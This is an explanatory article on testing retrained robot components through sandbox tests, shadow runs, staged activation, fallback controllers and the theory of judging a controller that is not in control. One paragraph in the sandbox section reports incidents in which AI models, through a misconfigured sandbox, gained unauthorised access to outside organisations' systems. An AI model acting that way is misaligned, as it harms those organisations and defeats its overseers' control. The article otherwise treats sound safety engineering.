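# Sandbox tests and shadow runs before a new learned robot component is activated

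## What sandbox tests and shadow runs are

A robot's software usually contains learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training, such as an object detector, a planner or a grasping skill. Sometimes a single learned network controls the whole machine. Engineers retrain these components as new data come in, and a retrained component can differ from its predecessor in ways nobody intended. Engineers can check it in two ways before it takes control of a robot. In a sandbox test, they run it in isolation, usually in a simulator, where its actions cannot affect the real machine. In a shadow run, they feed it live sensor data on the real robot but only record its outputs, while the version already in service continues to drive the motors.

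One example is a warehouse arm that lifts packages off a conveyor belt and sets them on small mobile robots. Its grasping network receives a camera image of a pile of packages and outputs a pick, which consists of a point to touch, an angle for the tool, and a set of suction cups to switch on. The arm carries out the pick, the camera takes a new image, and the network outputs the next pick. The engineers have retrained the network, and the new version scores better on the benchmark they use to compare training runs. They now have to decide whether to let it move the arm.

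Amazon's Robin arms are a close real counterpart. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet that handled up to 5 million packages a day, using a learned model to estimate each pick's chance of success. The researchers scored versions of the model by the probability that it ranks a random successful pick above a random failed one. On picks near the centres of packages, a version trained on more and newer data scored 0.755, against 0.725 for an older one. On picks from anywhere on a package, the newer version scored 0.802 and the older 0.807, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gain therefore depended on which picks were in the test set, and the ranking score doesn't measure the share of packages that an arm delivers.

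### The terms and the order of release

The network that moves the arm today is the active version, and the retrained network is the candidate until it is given control. For a sandbox test, the engineers connect the candidate to a simulated arm, heap virtual packages on a belt, and count the drops, collisions and retries. They can also make conditions worse on purpose. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for releasing new robot skills in stages, adds noise, delays and missing tools to the ordinary tasks.

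In a shadow run, the candidate receives the same camera images as the active version while the arm works. The software sends only the active version's pick to the motors but logs both picks. The divergence is the measured difference between the two outputs for the same image. For the arm, it might be the distance in centimetres between the two contact points, or whether both versions chose the same package.

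The results go to an activation gate, the rule or person that decides whether the candidate may take control. The arm's gate might require that the candidate cause no more simulated collisions than the active version, and that an engineer review the largest divergences. The gate in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), which decides from a sample of test episodes, wrongly rejects one in five sound candidates. A candidate that passes usually gets limited activation first, which web engineers call a canary release. It controls the robot, but only on two or three arms, for light boxes, or at reduced speed. If it performs badly, a rollback returns control to the previous version.

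The usual order is:

1. offline scoring on stored data
2. sandbox test
3. shadow run
4. limited activation
5. full activation

Risk increases down the list. Offline scoring uses only old picks with known outcomes, and a sandbox test can damage only virtual packages. A shadow run uses computing power on a working robot. From limited activation onwards, the candidate's errors have physical consequences.

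Published versions of the sequence have different numbers of stages. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a replay stage between the simulator and the shadow run, and delays full deployment until the team has also tested monitoring and rollback. Qin and colleagues count seven stages, because they start with registering the candidate and checking its compatibility with the rest of the software, and continue after activation with monitoring and rollback. In their scheme, the result at the gate also depends on where the candidate will be used. The same candidate may get full control in simulation and conditional control on a real robot, but fail the gate for a space shared with people. For rollback, the engineers can remove the new version altogether, return it to the sandbox or the shadow run, or limit it to settings with less at stake.

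### Open and closed loops

A component runs in a closed loop if its outputs change what it observes next, and in an open loop if they do not. The arm's network normally runs in a closed loop, since every pick rearranges the pile that appears in the next image. Some notation makes the two checks easy to compare. Let *s* be the state of the workcell (packages, belt, arm, suction cups), *o* the camera image of that state, and *f* the physical process that turns a state and a pick into the next state. Let *A* be the active version, *C* the candidate, and *g* the simulator's approximation of *f*. The next state is then:

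- in ordinary operation, *f*(*s*, *A*(*o*))
- in a sandbox test, *g*(*s*, *C*(*o*)), with *s* and *o* simulated as well
- in a shadow run, *f*(*s*, *A*(*o*)), while *C*(*o*) goes into a log

A sandbox test closes the loop in an artificial world, while a shadow run uses the real world but leaves the loop open. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of the two checks follow from this difference. The engineers care about the combination of the real world and a closed loop, *f*(*s*, *C*(*o*)), which occurs only once the candidate has control.

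Suppose a flat box lies on top of a crumpled plastic bag. The active version chooses to lift the box, and the candidate chooses the bag. In the sandbox, the simulated arm tugs at the bag, the box slides off, and the candidate must then handle the box wherever it lands. How informative this is depends on how accurately the simulator models sliding cardboard and creased plastic. In the shadow run, the real arm lifts the box away, and the next image shows an uncovered bag, which the candidate's own choice would not have produced. The engineers learn that the two versions disagreed about a real pile, but not whether the suction cups would have held the bag or what the pile would have looked like afterwards.

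Such effects accumulate over a sequence of picks. Li and colleagues point out in their account of the Robin fleet that picking the easy packages first makes the difficult ones easier, because it clears away whatever covers or crowds them. A candidate with a better picking order would gain from this in a closed loop, but a shadow run would not show the gain because the active version sets the order.

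Research on self-driving cars uses the same distinction. Open-loop tests commonly compare a planner's predicted path with an expert driver's recorded path. According to *CriticalScenes* (2026), a path that looks reasonable against the recording may lead to a different result when the planner has to replan repeatedly in a scene that responds to it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a planner on situations the expert encountered, while a closed-loop test scores it on situations its own driving creates.

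A loop can also be partly closed. In the driving benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator generates new observations as the tested car moves, but the other road users follow recorded paths and do not react to it. A sandbox for the arm could have the same defect if its virtual packages did not move when the gripper brushed against them.

### Log replay, A/B tests and runtime monitors

Several other procedures resemble a shadow run. They differ in where the inputs come from and in what controls the robot.

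| Procedure | Inputs | What controls the real robot | Do the candidate's outputs change later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Stored sensor data | Nothing | No |
| Sandbox test | Simulated sensor data | Nothing | Yes, in simulation |
| Shadow run | Live sensor data | Active version | No |
| A/B test | Live sensor data | Active version on some tasks, candidate on others | Yes, on the candidate's tasks |
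| Runtime monitor | Live sensor data | Active version, unless the monitor intervenes | There is no candidate |

Log replay is the method most similar to a shadow run, because the candidate doesn't control the arm in either. The engineers feed last month's images to the candidate and compare its picks with the ones the arm made. They can test every new candidate on the same images, and can choose images from picks that failed. A shadow run can't be repeated exactly, but it tests the candidate under current conditions, such as this week's packages and a dusty lens. It also uses the robot's own computer, on which the candidate has to finish its calculation before the arm needs the result.

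In an A/B test, both versions act, each on its own share of the work, and the engineers compare outcomes. Bista therefore calls A/B testing active and shadow mode passive. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, ran a large A/B test in workcells resembling Amazon's warehouses. The existing method made one million physical picks, and a learned method that adjusts each pick before the arm makes it made another million. The rate of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. The rate at which the arm lifted several packages at once rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%, and they suggest this may be because better picks also made the arm more capable of lifting things. A shadow run could have recorded how far the learned method moved each contact point, but not how many packages came up together, since the arm would never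 have made those picks.

A runtime safety monitor checks the controller in charge and can overrule it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the robotic form, runtime shielding, in which a separate mechanism predicts whether an action would break a safety constraint and, if so, alters the action or hands over to a certified backup controller before anything moves. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* discusses an older design, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one and switches between them based on a monitored condition. Simplex resembles a shadow run in having two controllers in one machine, but its high-assurance controller can take over at any moment. A candidate in a shadow run cannot, so if it outputs "stop" while the active version outputs "continue", the arm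 continues.

Shadow runs are also called shadow mode, silent testing or, for the research car in *EDGAR* (2023), ghost mode, in which the driving software runs while the car's electronics cut it off from every actuator. The technique has uses besides release testing. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), modules in shadow mode on a real vehicle compute reward signals from live sensor data for the researchers to study, and are not candidates for control. The "shadow driving" that the magazine article *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (2019) attacks is the opposite practice, in which the system under test drives on public roads while a person in the driver's seat watches and stands ready to intervene.

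### Why web-service practice does not carry over directly

Canary releases, shadow deployments and automatic rollbacks are standard practice in web services. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends trying each change on a small portion of traffic before exposing it to more. AWS's *Testing models with shadow variants* describes a built-in way to run a new model alongside the one in production. Both methods rely on requests being plentiful and easy to copy. A web service can send the same request to two versions, return one answer to the user and store the other for comparison.

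An image from the arm's camera is just as easy to copy, but only one version can control the arm at a time. Once the active version has taken the box, nobody can try the candidate's pick on the same pile. In their comparison with web practice, Qin and colleagues name "single actuator" as the obstacle and place the shadow run in a parallel simulator. This would show the results of the candidate's picks, but the shadow run would then depend on a simulator, as the sandbox test does. In their simpler definition of the shadow stage, the candidate runs on live inputs without control.

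An operator with many robots can still divide the work between versions. In the Robin fleet, Li and colleagues gave each of six ranking methods a small percentage of the picks, about 1.16 million, and found success rates from 90.57% to 93.73%. But robots differ from one another more than servers do. The Robin workcells varied in arm model, gripping tool and surroundings, so a good result on three arms may be partly due to those particular arms.

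Physical actions are also hard to undo. A web service that returns a bad page can often send a correct one a moment later. When the arm drops a package beside the belt, a person has to fetch it, and Li and colleagues (2025) note that the package may block the workcell, be damaged or go missing. For a mobile robot or a car, the equivalent event may be a collision. Limited activation therefore puts real objects and sometimes people at risk from the first minute, which is a large part of the reason to learn as much as possible from the checks that come before it.

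Finally, a robot's state persists from one decision to the next. Many web requests are independent of each other, and Google's guidance on software deployment advises letting the old version finish its open requests before a switch. Rolling back a web service means routing traffic back to the old software. A robot arm offers no equally clean point to switch. At the moment of a rollback, it may be holding a package in mid-air, above a pile that the new version has rearranged, with a suction cup that has been wearing out for weeks. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable portion of their 2023 model's mistakes to hardware faults such as a malfunctioning cup. Besides restoring the old software, engineers must bring the robot to a safe stopping point and confirm that its permissions and limits still fit the restored version, which then starts work in whatever physical situation the new version left.

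## How the two checks are built

In both checks, the candidate receives the same kind of input as the active version, and a barrier keeps its outputs from reaching the motors. A sandbox test carries out the candidate's actions in a simulator, while a shadow run only logs them. Engineers have to make sure the barrier blocks every output. They also have to make the candidate behave as it would if it were controlling the robot, which is harder, especially in a shadow run.

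### The sandbox test step by step

Engineers first load the candidate behind the same interface as the active version. The arm's software takes every pick in fixed units and a fixed coordinate frame. If the candidate returns radians where the software uses degrees, most picks will fail, however good the network is. Qin and colleagues give each version of a skill a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists its inputs and outputs, the other software it needs and the permissions it requires. A program compares the candidate's manifest with the active version's before any task starts. Their version registry also has separate views of active versions, candidates and earlier versions. The robot's planner reads only the active view, so it cannot call a candidate by accident.

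Next, engineers cut the candidate's access to actuators and networks. In the prototype, the candidate runs inside its own wrapper, with a separate measurement channel and a separate set of runtime rules. On an ordinary robot computer, this could be a separate process without motor drivers, on a network that leads only to the simulator. Isolation can fail unnoticed. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents from cybersecurity tests in which its models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, which the company believes would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Before a robot test, engineers can check the isolation from inside the sandbox by sending a harmless request to a real motor controller and confirming that it never arrives.

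The candidate then goes through three kinds of test, which Qin and colleagues' sandbox offers as separate modes. Canonical-task mode measures ordinary performance. Its tasks are grasping an object, aligning it with a slot or tray, and placing it in a marked region, and the simulator varies the positions of the object, the arm and the target. For the warehouse arm, the equivalent would be a large set of virtual piles. If the active version clears 940 of 1,000 piles and the candidate clears 950 of a different 1,000, the candidate may have had easier piles. Giving both versions the same piles avoids this problem and lets engineers inspect each pile that only one version cleared.

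Perturbation mode repeats the tasks under disturbances such as timing drift and corrupted observations. Engineers might blur the arm's camera image, delay each pick, or disable a suction cup. Raising one disturbance in small steps shows where each version starts to fail. For example, the candidate and the active version may score the same under clean conditions, but the candidate may fail at a delay of 80 milliseconds while the active version tolerates 150. Delays of around 80 milliseconds are common on a busy robot computer, so the clean score would be misleading.

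In adversarial-governance mode, the testers try to provoke forbidden actions. The faulty skills that Qin and colleagues wrote for their experiments suggest checking whether a skill requests direct access to an actuator, opens a new communication channel, or works in a wider area than the runtime rules cover. For the arm, the engineers could put the only reachable package just beyond the permitted workspace. They should record the candidate's request separately from the rule's response, because a blocked pick shows both that the rule worked and that the candidate requested a forbidden motion.

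That request matters because runtime rules miss some violations. The prototype reuses a runtime layer from *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). The layer checks each action before the robot performs it and monitors the action as it runs. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution. A sandbox log without alarms is therefore limited evidence that no violation occurred, particularly in the middle of a movement.

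Each sandbox run produces a structured trace, in which Qin and colleagues record the version, task, inputs, outputs, duration, number of retries, anomalies, runtime rules that the candidate triggered, and any recovery procedure that started. From many traces they compute six averages for each version: success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. The software then measures the distance between the candidate's averages and those of the version it would replace. It treats a candidate as suspicious if success rises while a safety-related average gets much worse, so a candidate can fail the sandbox despite a higher success rate.

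### The data path of a shadow run

A shadow run needs two processes. One controls the robot, and the other runs the candidate and writes the log:

```
robot process, at every control step:
    o = read_sensors()              # one snapshot with an id and a time
    a = active.act(o)
    send_to_motors(a)
    send_to_shadow(copy(o), a)      # returns at once; drops o if queue is full

shadow process, for each (o, a) it receives:
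    c = candidate.act(o)            # no route from here to the motors
    log(o.id, o.time, now(), a, c,
        output_diff = distance(a, c),
        rule_diff   = compare(check_rules(a), check_rules(c)),
        context     = o.task)
```

The snapshot holds the readings of all sensors under one identifier. If the two processes read the camera separately, they may get different frames, and the log will record a difference between frames as a difference between versions. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, do without shared inputs. They let each controller sample the machine on its own schedule because they judge a controller by its effect on the machine. In a shadow run the candidate has no effect on the machine, so the comparison depends on identical inputs.

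The barrier has to cover more than the motors. A candidate for the arm might also reserve a package in the warehouse database, change the camera's exposure, or ask a mobile robot to approach. Each of these would alter what the active version does next. But if they are blocked, the candidate waits for replies that never come, so engineers may have to supply substitutes.

The candidate can also disturb the active version by using up processor time. Sha and colleagues describe two protections against this danger in new control software. The system can count the processor cycles that the new code uses and compare them with an expected value, or it can give the trusted code higher priority. Under the priority scheme, a slow candidate delays only itself, and in the pseudocode above, its queue fills and the software drops snapshots. The log should record every gap. Gaps are likely to occur when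 the computer is busiest, for instance when many packages are in view, and the engineers may most want to compare those scenes.

The software has to pair the two outputs by snapshot, not by arrival time. If the conveyor moves at half a metre per second and the log pairs outputs from images taken 40 milliseconds apart, two identical choices of contact point will appear 2 centimetres apart. The log should still record each output's finishing time separately, because a correct pick that arrives too late would fail in service.

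Logging only some of the outputs to save space can also create a false pattern. The textbook chapter *Implementation*, on industrial controllers, gives the example of a disturbance that repeats every 1.2 seconds. Sampled once a second, it looks like a wave that repeats every 6 seconds. An engineer who found such a wave in a divergence log could spend days looking for a slow drift that doesn't exist.

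### Three levels of divergence

Qin and colleagues compare the two versions at three levels:

| Level | What the software compares | Example from the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The two commands for the same input | The contact points are 4 cm apart |
| Rule and alarm signals | The runtime rules and alarms that each version triggers | Only the candidate's pick leaves the permitted workspace |
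| Execution traces | Patterns over a task, such as duration and number of retries | The candidate proposes far more repeat attempts |

The difference in outputs is the easiest measure to compute but the hardest to interpret, because two picks on different packages may both be good. An engineer who treats every large difference as an error will reject useful candidates. Sha and colleagues use the term analytic redundancy for two controllers that meet the same requirements without giving the same results. They note that the outputs of such controllers still often correlate, most strongly when the machine is far from its target, because any reasonable controller will then push hard towards it. A difference in the divergence log is therefore stronger evidence of a fault when the robot is far from its target. When a mobile robot is a few centimetres from its charging dock, two sound versions may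 steer differently. If it is three metres off course and the versions steer in opposite directions, at least one of them probably has a fault.

Comparing rule and alarm signals also helps show which differences have consequences. A 1-centimetre difference in the contact point usually doesn't matter, but it does if it moves the gripper across a safety boundary. This comparison can find only problems that a rule or alarm already covers.

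Qin and colleagues also compare traces, and one of their examples shows why. A new version of a grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check before the grasp. The force stays below the hard limit, so each action passes the rules when checked individually. But over many grasps, the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%. Recovery also gets worse, because the procedure for undoing a failed grasp relied on the alignment check.

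A pure shadow run can't measure most of this, because the candidate never grips anything. Engineers can see from the log that the candidate would press harder and omit the check, but they must infer the rest. Getting full traces requires the parallel simulator in Qin and colleagues' design. In their simulated experiments, only the shadow stage found retry problems. A pure shadow run can't measure these either, so a shadow run on a physical robot might miss them without an accurate simulator.

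### Why the candidate's internal state drifts

In the setup described so far, the candidate's output depends only on the latest snapshot. Many controllers and robot policies also keep information from one step to the next, and this internal state can become wrong when the robot doesn't execute the candidate's commands.

The effect is easiest to calculate for an integrator, a running sum of past errors that many controllers use to remove small, lasting deviations. Suppose the active version holds a mobile robot steadily at its target speed of 1 metre per second. Let *e* be the speed error that the candidate computes, and let its throttle command be *u* = *Ke* + *z*, where *z* is the integrator, which grows at the rate *Ie*, and *K* and *I* are constants. The candidate uses a slightly different calibration and measures 0.98 metres per second, so it computes an error of 0.02. If it were in control,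 it would speed the robot up by about 0.02 metres per second, and the error would vanish. In a shadow run the speed never changes, so the error stays. With *I* = 0.5, the integrator grows by 0.01 every second, and after 100 seconds it has added the equivalent of full throttle. The log then shows a very large difference between the two versions' throttle commands, although they would drive at almost the same speed.

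A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, an internal set of numbers that it updates at every step and that may encode how far a task has progressed. Some networks also take their own recent actions as input. In a shadow run the robot doesn't carry out the candidate's actions, so the candidate receives a history that contradicts the images. For example, it may have proposed closing the gripper half a second ago, while the current image shows the gripper open.

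Queued actions can also make the candidate diverge from the active version during a shadow run, even if both are equally good. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* documents a tool for running trained policies on real robots. For large, slow networks, the tool computes a chunk of future actions in the background while the robot carries out earlier ones, and it blends each new chunk with the previous one. The control loop runs at 30 steps per second by default, so a chunk of 30 actions covers one second. By the end of that second, the active version may have moved the arm somewhere else, and the candidate's last queued actions then apply to a position that the arm never reached. The divergence grows with the age of the action.

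### Three remedies and what they distort

The simplest remedy is to reset the candidate's internal state at fixed intervals or at the start of each task. This limits how far the state can drift, but it also hides faults that build up slowly. In the continuous recording mode that Hugging Face describes, the hidden state and the action queue persist between recorded episodes. If a robot will work this way, a shadow run that resets before each episode tests a different system from the one that will go into service. Resetting mid-task is worse, because the candidate then has to continue a movement with no record of how it began.

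At each step, engineers can also replace the candidate's last proposal in its action history with the command that the motors received, so that the history agrees with the images. However, if the candidate has learned that the next action usually resembles the last one, it will tend to continue whatever the active version has been doing. This brings the two outputs closer together, so the logged difference is too small. The same happens with queued actions if the software blends the candidate's new chunk with the actions that the arm carried out.

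Control engineers usually remedy this with tracking mode, in which the software continually adjusts the waiting controller's internal state so that its output follows that of the controller in charge. *Bumpless Control Transfer*, an example in MathWorks' documentation for its simulation software, shows this for a controller with an integrator. The waiting controller receives the other controller's signal through an extra input, and both have the same output at the moment of the switch.

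For the mobile robot, let *a* be the throttle that the active version applies. Tracking changes the growth rate of the integrator from *Ie* to *Ie* + *T*(*a* − *u*), where *T* sets how strongly the candidate follows. The integrator stops growing when the two terms cancel, at which point

*u* − *a* = *Ie* / *T*.

With *Ie* = 0.01 as before and *T* = 5, the difference settles at 0.002, or 0.2% of full throttle. Tracking stops the runaway but also removes most of the divergence, and doubling *T* would halve what remains. The logged difference therefore depends partly on a setting the engineers chose. The correction term, *T*(*a* − *u*), retains some of the information missing from the difference. It settles at −0.01 per second, which exactly offsets the growth the integrator would otherwise have had. An engineer who uses tracking during a shadow run should therefore log the correction as well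 as the output.

None of the three remedies closes the loop, so the choice depends on what the log is for. Short free runs from a known state distort least when the log is used to judge the candidate's decisions, while tracking is better when it is used to prepare the candidate to take over.

### Handing over without a jolt

When a controller takes over with an output far from its predecessor's, the motor command changes suddenly. For the robot above, it could jump from part throttle to full throttle between two control steps. Control engineers call a switch without such a jump a bumpless transfer. *Steady-State Bumpless Transfer Under Controller Uncertainty* states the requirement as making the waiting controller's output equal to the active controller's before the switch. But a shadow run is meant to reveal where the outputs differ, so the candidate has to run freely until shortly before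 activation, then change to some form of preparation for the switch.

Sha and colleagues set out such a sequence in 1995 for replacing industrial control software while the machine runs:

1. The system creates the new unit.
2. It supplies the unit with current inputs and any state information from the old one. The unit starts computing, and the system monitors its output without using it.
3. The system waits for the output to synchronise or settle.
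4. It turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new one's.

The second step is effectively a shadow run, although its main purpose is to let the new unit settle. Sha and colleagues warn that a unit without the right state information may behave erratically when it goes into service. If several units have to change together, such as an object detector and the planner that uses its results, the system waits until all have settled and then switches them at the same time. If any switch fails, the system can return to the old units.

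A more exact method computes the state that the new controller should have. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) applies it to a turbine with two controllers running in parallel, one that maximises power and one that follows a power target. When the wind or the target requires a switch, the software looks for the internal state of the incoming controller whose hypothetical past inputs and outputs best match the turbine's real ones. The incoming controller then continues almost as if it had been controlling the turbine all along.

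This calculation requires accurate equations for the controller. *Steady-State Bumpless Transfer Under Controller Uncertainty* finds that leading methods fail to bring the two outputs together when the model of the waiting controller differs from the installed one. A large neural network has no short set of equations to solve, but engineers can approximate the method by feeding the network the last few seconds of real observations and executed actions before the switch. This gives it a plausible memory, but doesn't guarantee that its first command will be close to the previous controller's last one.

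Some candidates have no memory to adjust, because their output depends only on the current image. For these, the software can blend the two versions' commands, shifting from the active version's to the candidate's over about half a second. Blending works for throttle settings, but it can be dangerous when the versions choose different actions. If one version steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the robot into the pillar. For the arm, the point halfway between two good picks may be the gap between two packages. It is safer to switch versions between tasks, when the gripper is empty and the arm is still.

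Some industrial controllers output a change in the command instead of its full value, which *Implementation* notes makes it easy to alter their settings without a bump. A robot policy that outputs small movements from the current position has a similar advantage, because its first command starts from wherever the arm is. The software still has to switch to the new policy between two control steps. Qin and colleagues point to LITHE, a system that links new control laws into a loop running 1,000 times a second without interrupting it.

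### The fallback controller and the Simplex architecture

After the handover, the robot needs a way to switch back. Sha and colleagues described a design for this in 1995, the Simplex architecture, which they developed so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running machine even if the new software had errors. They describe a factory whose research department had found a better process. The factory never adopted it because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager opposed another change.

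Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote did not solve this. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgrade, however good it is. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. Instead of comparing outputs, they check whether the machine stays within safe limits. They divide its states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the distance from the operational states to the nearest mishap state. New code can control the machine in unfamiliar ways as long as it stays within the specified limits.

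A trusted safety unit stands between the new code and the rest of the system and handles the new code's communication, which may include commands to devices. If the new code breaks the limits, the trusted controller takes over. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. They invited the audience to change the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) later demonstrated the architecture on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors.

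The time needed to switch back determines how wide the safety margin has to be. For a version of Simplex with three computers, Sha and colleagues prove that the system removes a faulty controller within two sampling periods after its fault becomes detectable, using the longest sampling period of the three computers. If that period is 50 milliseconds, removal takes up to 100 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1 metre per second can travel 10 centimetres in that time, before it starts to brake.

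Kloos and Majumdar, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, study a supervisor that returns control to the old controller when the new one might take the system out of its safe states. If the supervisor later lets the new controller return, the two may alternate. A standard result in control theory is that arbitrary switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable alone. A supervisor therefore needs a rule for when the new controller may return, such as a minimum waiting time or a person's approval.

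The Simplex design has two weak points when it is applied to learned components. First, if the old version keeps running after activation so that it can take over quickly, it is now in a shadow run, and its integrators, memory and action queue drift as the candidate's did before. It needs tracking or a fresh start from recent data before it gets control back. Second, restoring the software's state is only part of a rollback. Qin and colleagues note that a real arm may have to return to a safe pose while it is in contact with other objects. Their simulator avoids this problem by restoring an earlier physical state instantly.

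The old version is also usually a neural network. Its service record comes from situations that its own actions produced, and the new version may leave the robot in one outside that record. Simplex assumes a fallback that engineers can trust in any state where it may have to take over. A robot may therefore need a third, much simpler controller that only brings it to a safe stop. For an arm bolted to the floor, that can mean braking and holding its position. A drone has to land first, and a walking robot has to keep its balance until it can sit down.

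## What theory says about judging a component that is not in control

A shadow run records how the robot performs under *f*(*s*, *A*(*o*)), with the active version in control, but engineers want to know how it would perform under *f*(*s*, *C*(*o*)), with the candidate in control. No method can always work this out from the log, because the candidate's actions can take the robot into states that the active version never reaches. But engineers can calculate how far apart the two versions' results could be, which depends mainly on how often the versions disagree.

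### The disagreement bound

Suppose the warehouse arm makes *T* picks in a run, and a pick has a loss of 1 if the arm drops the package and 0 otherwise. The active and candidate versions are both deterministic, so each always chooses the same pick for the same image. While the active version controls the arm, the candidate would choose differently at each pick with probability *e*.

Now imagine two runs that start with the same pile and have the same luck, one under each version. They stay identical until the versions first choose different picks. Up to that point the arm is in states that the active version reaches, so a shadow run measures the right disagreement rate. The chance that the runs have separated by pick *t* is at most *te*, the sum of the chances of disagreement at each pick so far. Once they have separated, their costs can differ by at most 1 per pick. Over the whole run, the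 expected difference in dropped packages is therefore at most

*e* + 2*e* + … + *Te* = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2.

This limit grows roughly with the square of the run's length, because a longer run gives the versions more chances to disagree and leaves more picks that can go wrong after they do. If engineers know only the average of *e* over a run, the limit is about twice as high, *T*²*e*, since the disagreements may all come early. For example, in runs of 100 picks, an average rate of 0.001 could mean that the versions disagree about the first pick in one run out of ten and never otherwise. If the candidate drops all 100 packages in those runs and the active version drops none, the difference averaged over all runs is 10 packages per run.

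The bound comes from research on imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Here the expert corresponds to the active version and the copy to the candidate. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the copy's errors compound and derived a limit on how much worse than the expert it can perform. This limit grows with the square of the task's length, *T*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the limit as *T*²*e* and note that the gap does grow this way in some problems. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short calculation for a copy that errs independently with probability *e* at each step and cannot recover after its first error. The table compares these figures for runs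 of 100 picks.

| | *e* = 0.001 | *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the runs have separated by the end | At most 10% | At most 100% |
| Extra drops if errors are independent and the arm never recovers | 4.9 | 37.2 |
| Limit on extra drops, same rate at every pick | 5.05 | 50.5 |
| Limit on extra drops, only the average rate known | 10 | 100 |

A candidate that agrees with the active version on 99% of picks could therefore still be far worse. Even at 99.9% agreement, the limit may be too loose to base a decision on. If the active version drops one package in 100, the candidate could drop six in 100.

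### Recovery and clustered disagreements

These limits allow for a robot that never recovers from a different action, but many robots do recover. If the arm takes the bag before the box, it may clear the pile with one extra pick. Ross and colleagues prove that if the expert could take over after any wrong action and finish at an additional cost of at most *u*, the total extra cost is at most *uTe*, which grows only in proportion to *T*. However, they measure *e* in the states that the copy reaches when it acts, and a shadow run doesn't visit those states.

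Swapping the two versions in the proof gives a limit that suits a shadow run. Let *u* be the most that one disputed pick can change the total cost if the candidate makes every later pick. The two versions' expected costs then differ by at most *uTe*, where *e* is measured while the active version acts. For *u* = 2, *T* = 100 and *e* = 0.01, the limit is 2 drops instead of 50.5.

The log doesn't contain *u*, because the candidate never made the later picks, but engineers can estimate it in the sandbox. They rebuild each logged disagreement in the simulator, try each version's pick, and let the candidate finish both runs. Multiplying the average difference in cost by the expected number of disagreements per run estimates how much the versions' total costs differ. This is more efficient than simulating whole runs in which the versions mostly agree, but the estimate is only as accurate as the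 simulator.

Counting runs as well as steps can also tighten the limit. Let *p* be the share of runs with at least one disagreement. Only those runs can turn out differently, so the expected costs differ by at most *pT*. Suppose the versions disagree on half the picks in 2% of runs and never in the rest. The average disagreement rate is 0.01, which alone doesn't rule out any difference in cost over 100 picks, but *pT* is only 2. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) also analyse whole runs instead of single steps in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They prove that the quadratic growth disappears for some copies of a deterministic expert if one network handles every step and is trained with a suitable error measure. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and a video game, the copy's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run.

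### When the outputs are continuous

A disagreement rate is useful for choices such as which package to lift, but two networks that output a steering angle will almost never produce exactly the same number, so *e* is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Engineers usually log the distance between the outputs instead, but a serious fault may change the output only slightly.

One example is a balancing robot whose tilt grows by 20% per step if nothing corrects it. The active version's command subtracts 70% of the current tilt, so half remains after each step. The candidate's command subtracts 10%, so the tilt grows by 10% per step. While the active version keeps the tilt near 0.1 degrees, the two commands differ by only 0.06 degrees. If the candidate took over, the same tilt would pass 10 degrees after 49 steps.

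This robot is unstable without control, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can grow similarly in a machine that settles down by itself. They study a smooth, deterministic copy of an expert, trained only on the expert's recordings. For some machines, the copy's error when it is in control exceeds its error in the states the expert visited by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two machines that can't be distinguished from the recordings. Each has an expert that would destabilise the other machine, so a copy that imitates closely enough will destabilise one of them.

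The theorem covers worst cases. In the paper's simulations, networks that output several actions at a time had much smaller errors. The paper also proves that the problem is limited if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. This suggests that a shadow run should include periods when people bump the robot or load it unevenly. At a tilt of 2 degrees, the two balancing commands would differ by 1.2 degrees, which is much easier to notice in a log.

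### Why an improvement is hard to confirm

The disagreement bound applies in both directions, so a candidate that rarely disagrees with the active version can't be much worse or much better than it.

Suppose the active version fails to clear 50 of 1,000 piles, and the candidate disagrees with it at least once on 30 piles, including 25 of the failures. The candidate would have made the same picks on the other 970 piles and failed on 25 of them. It could have failed on any number of the 30 disputed piles, from none to all. Its total would therefore have been between 25 and 55 failures, which means it could have failed half as often as the active version or slightly more often.

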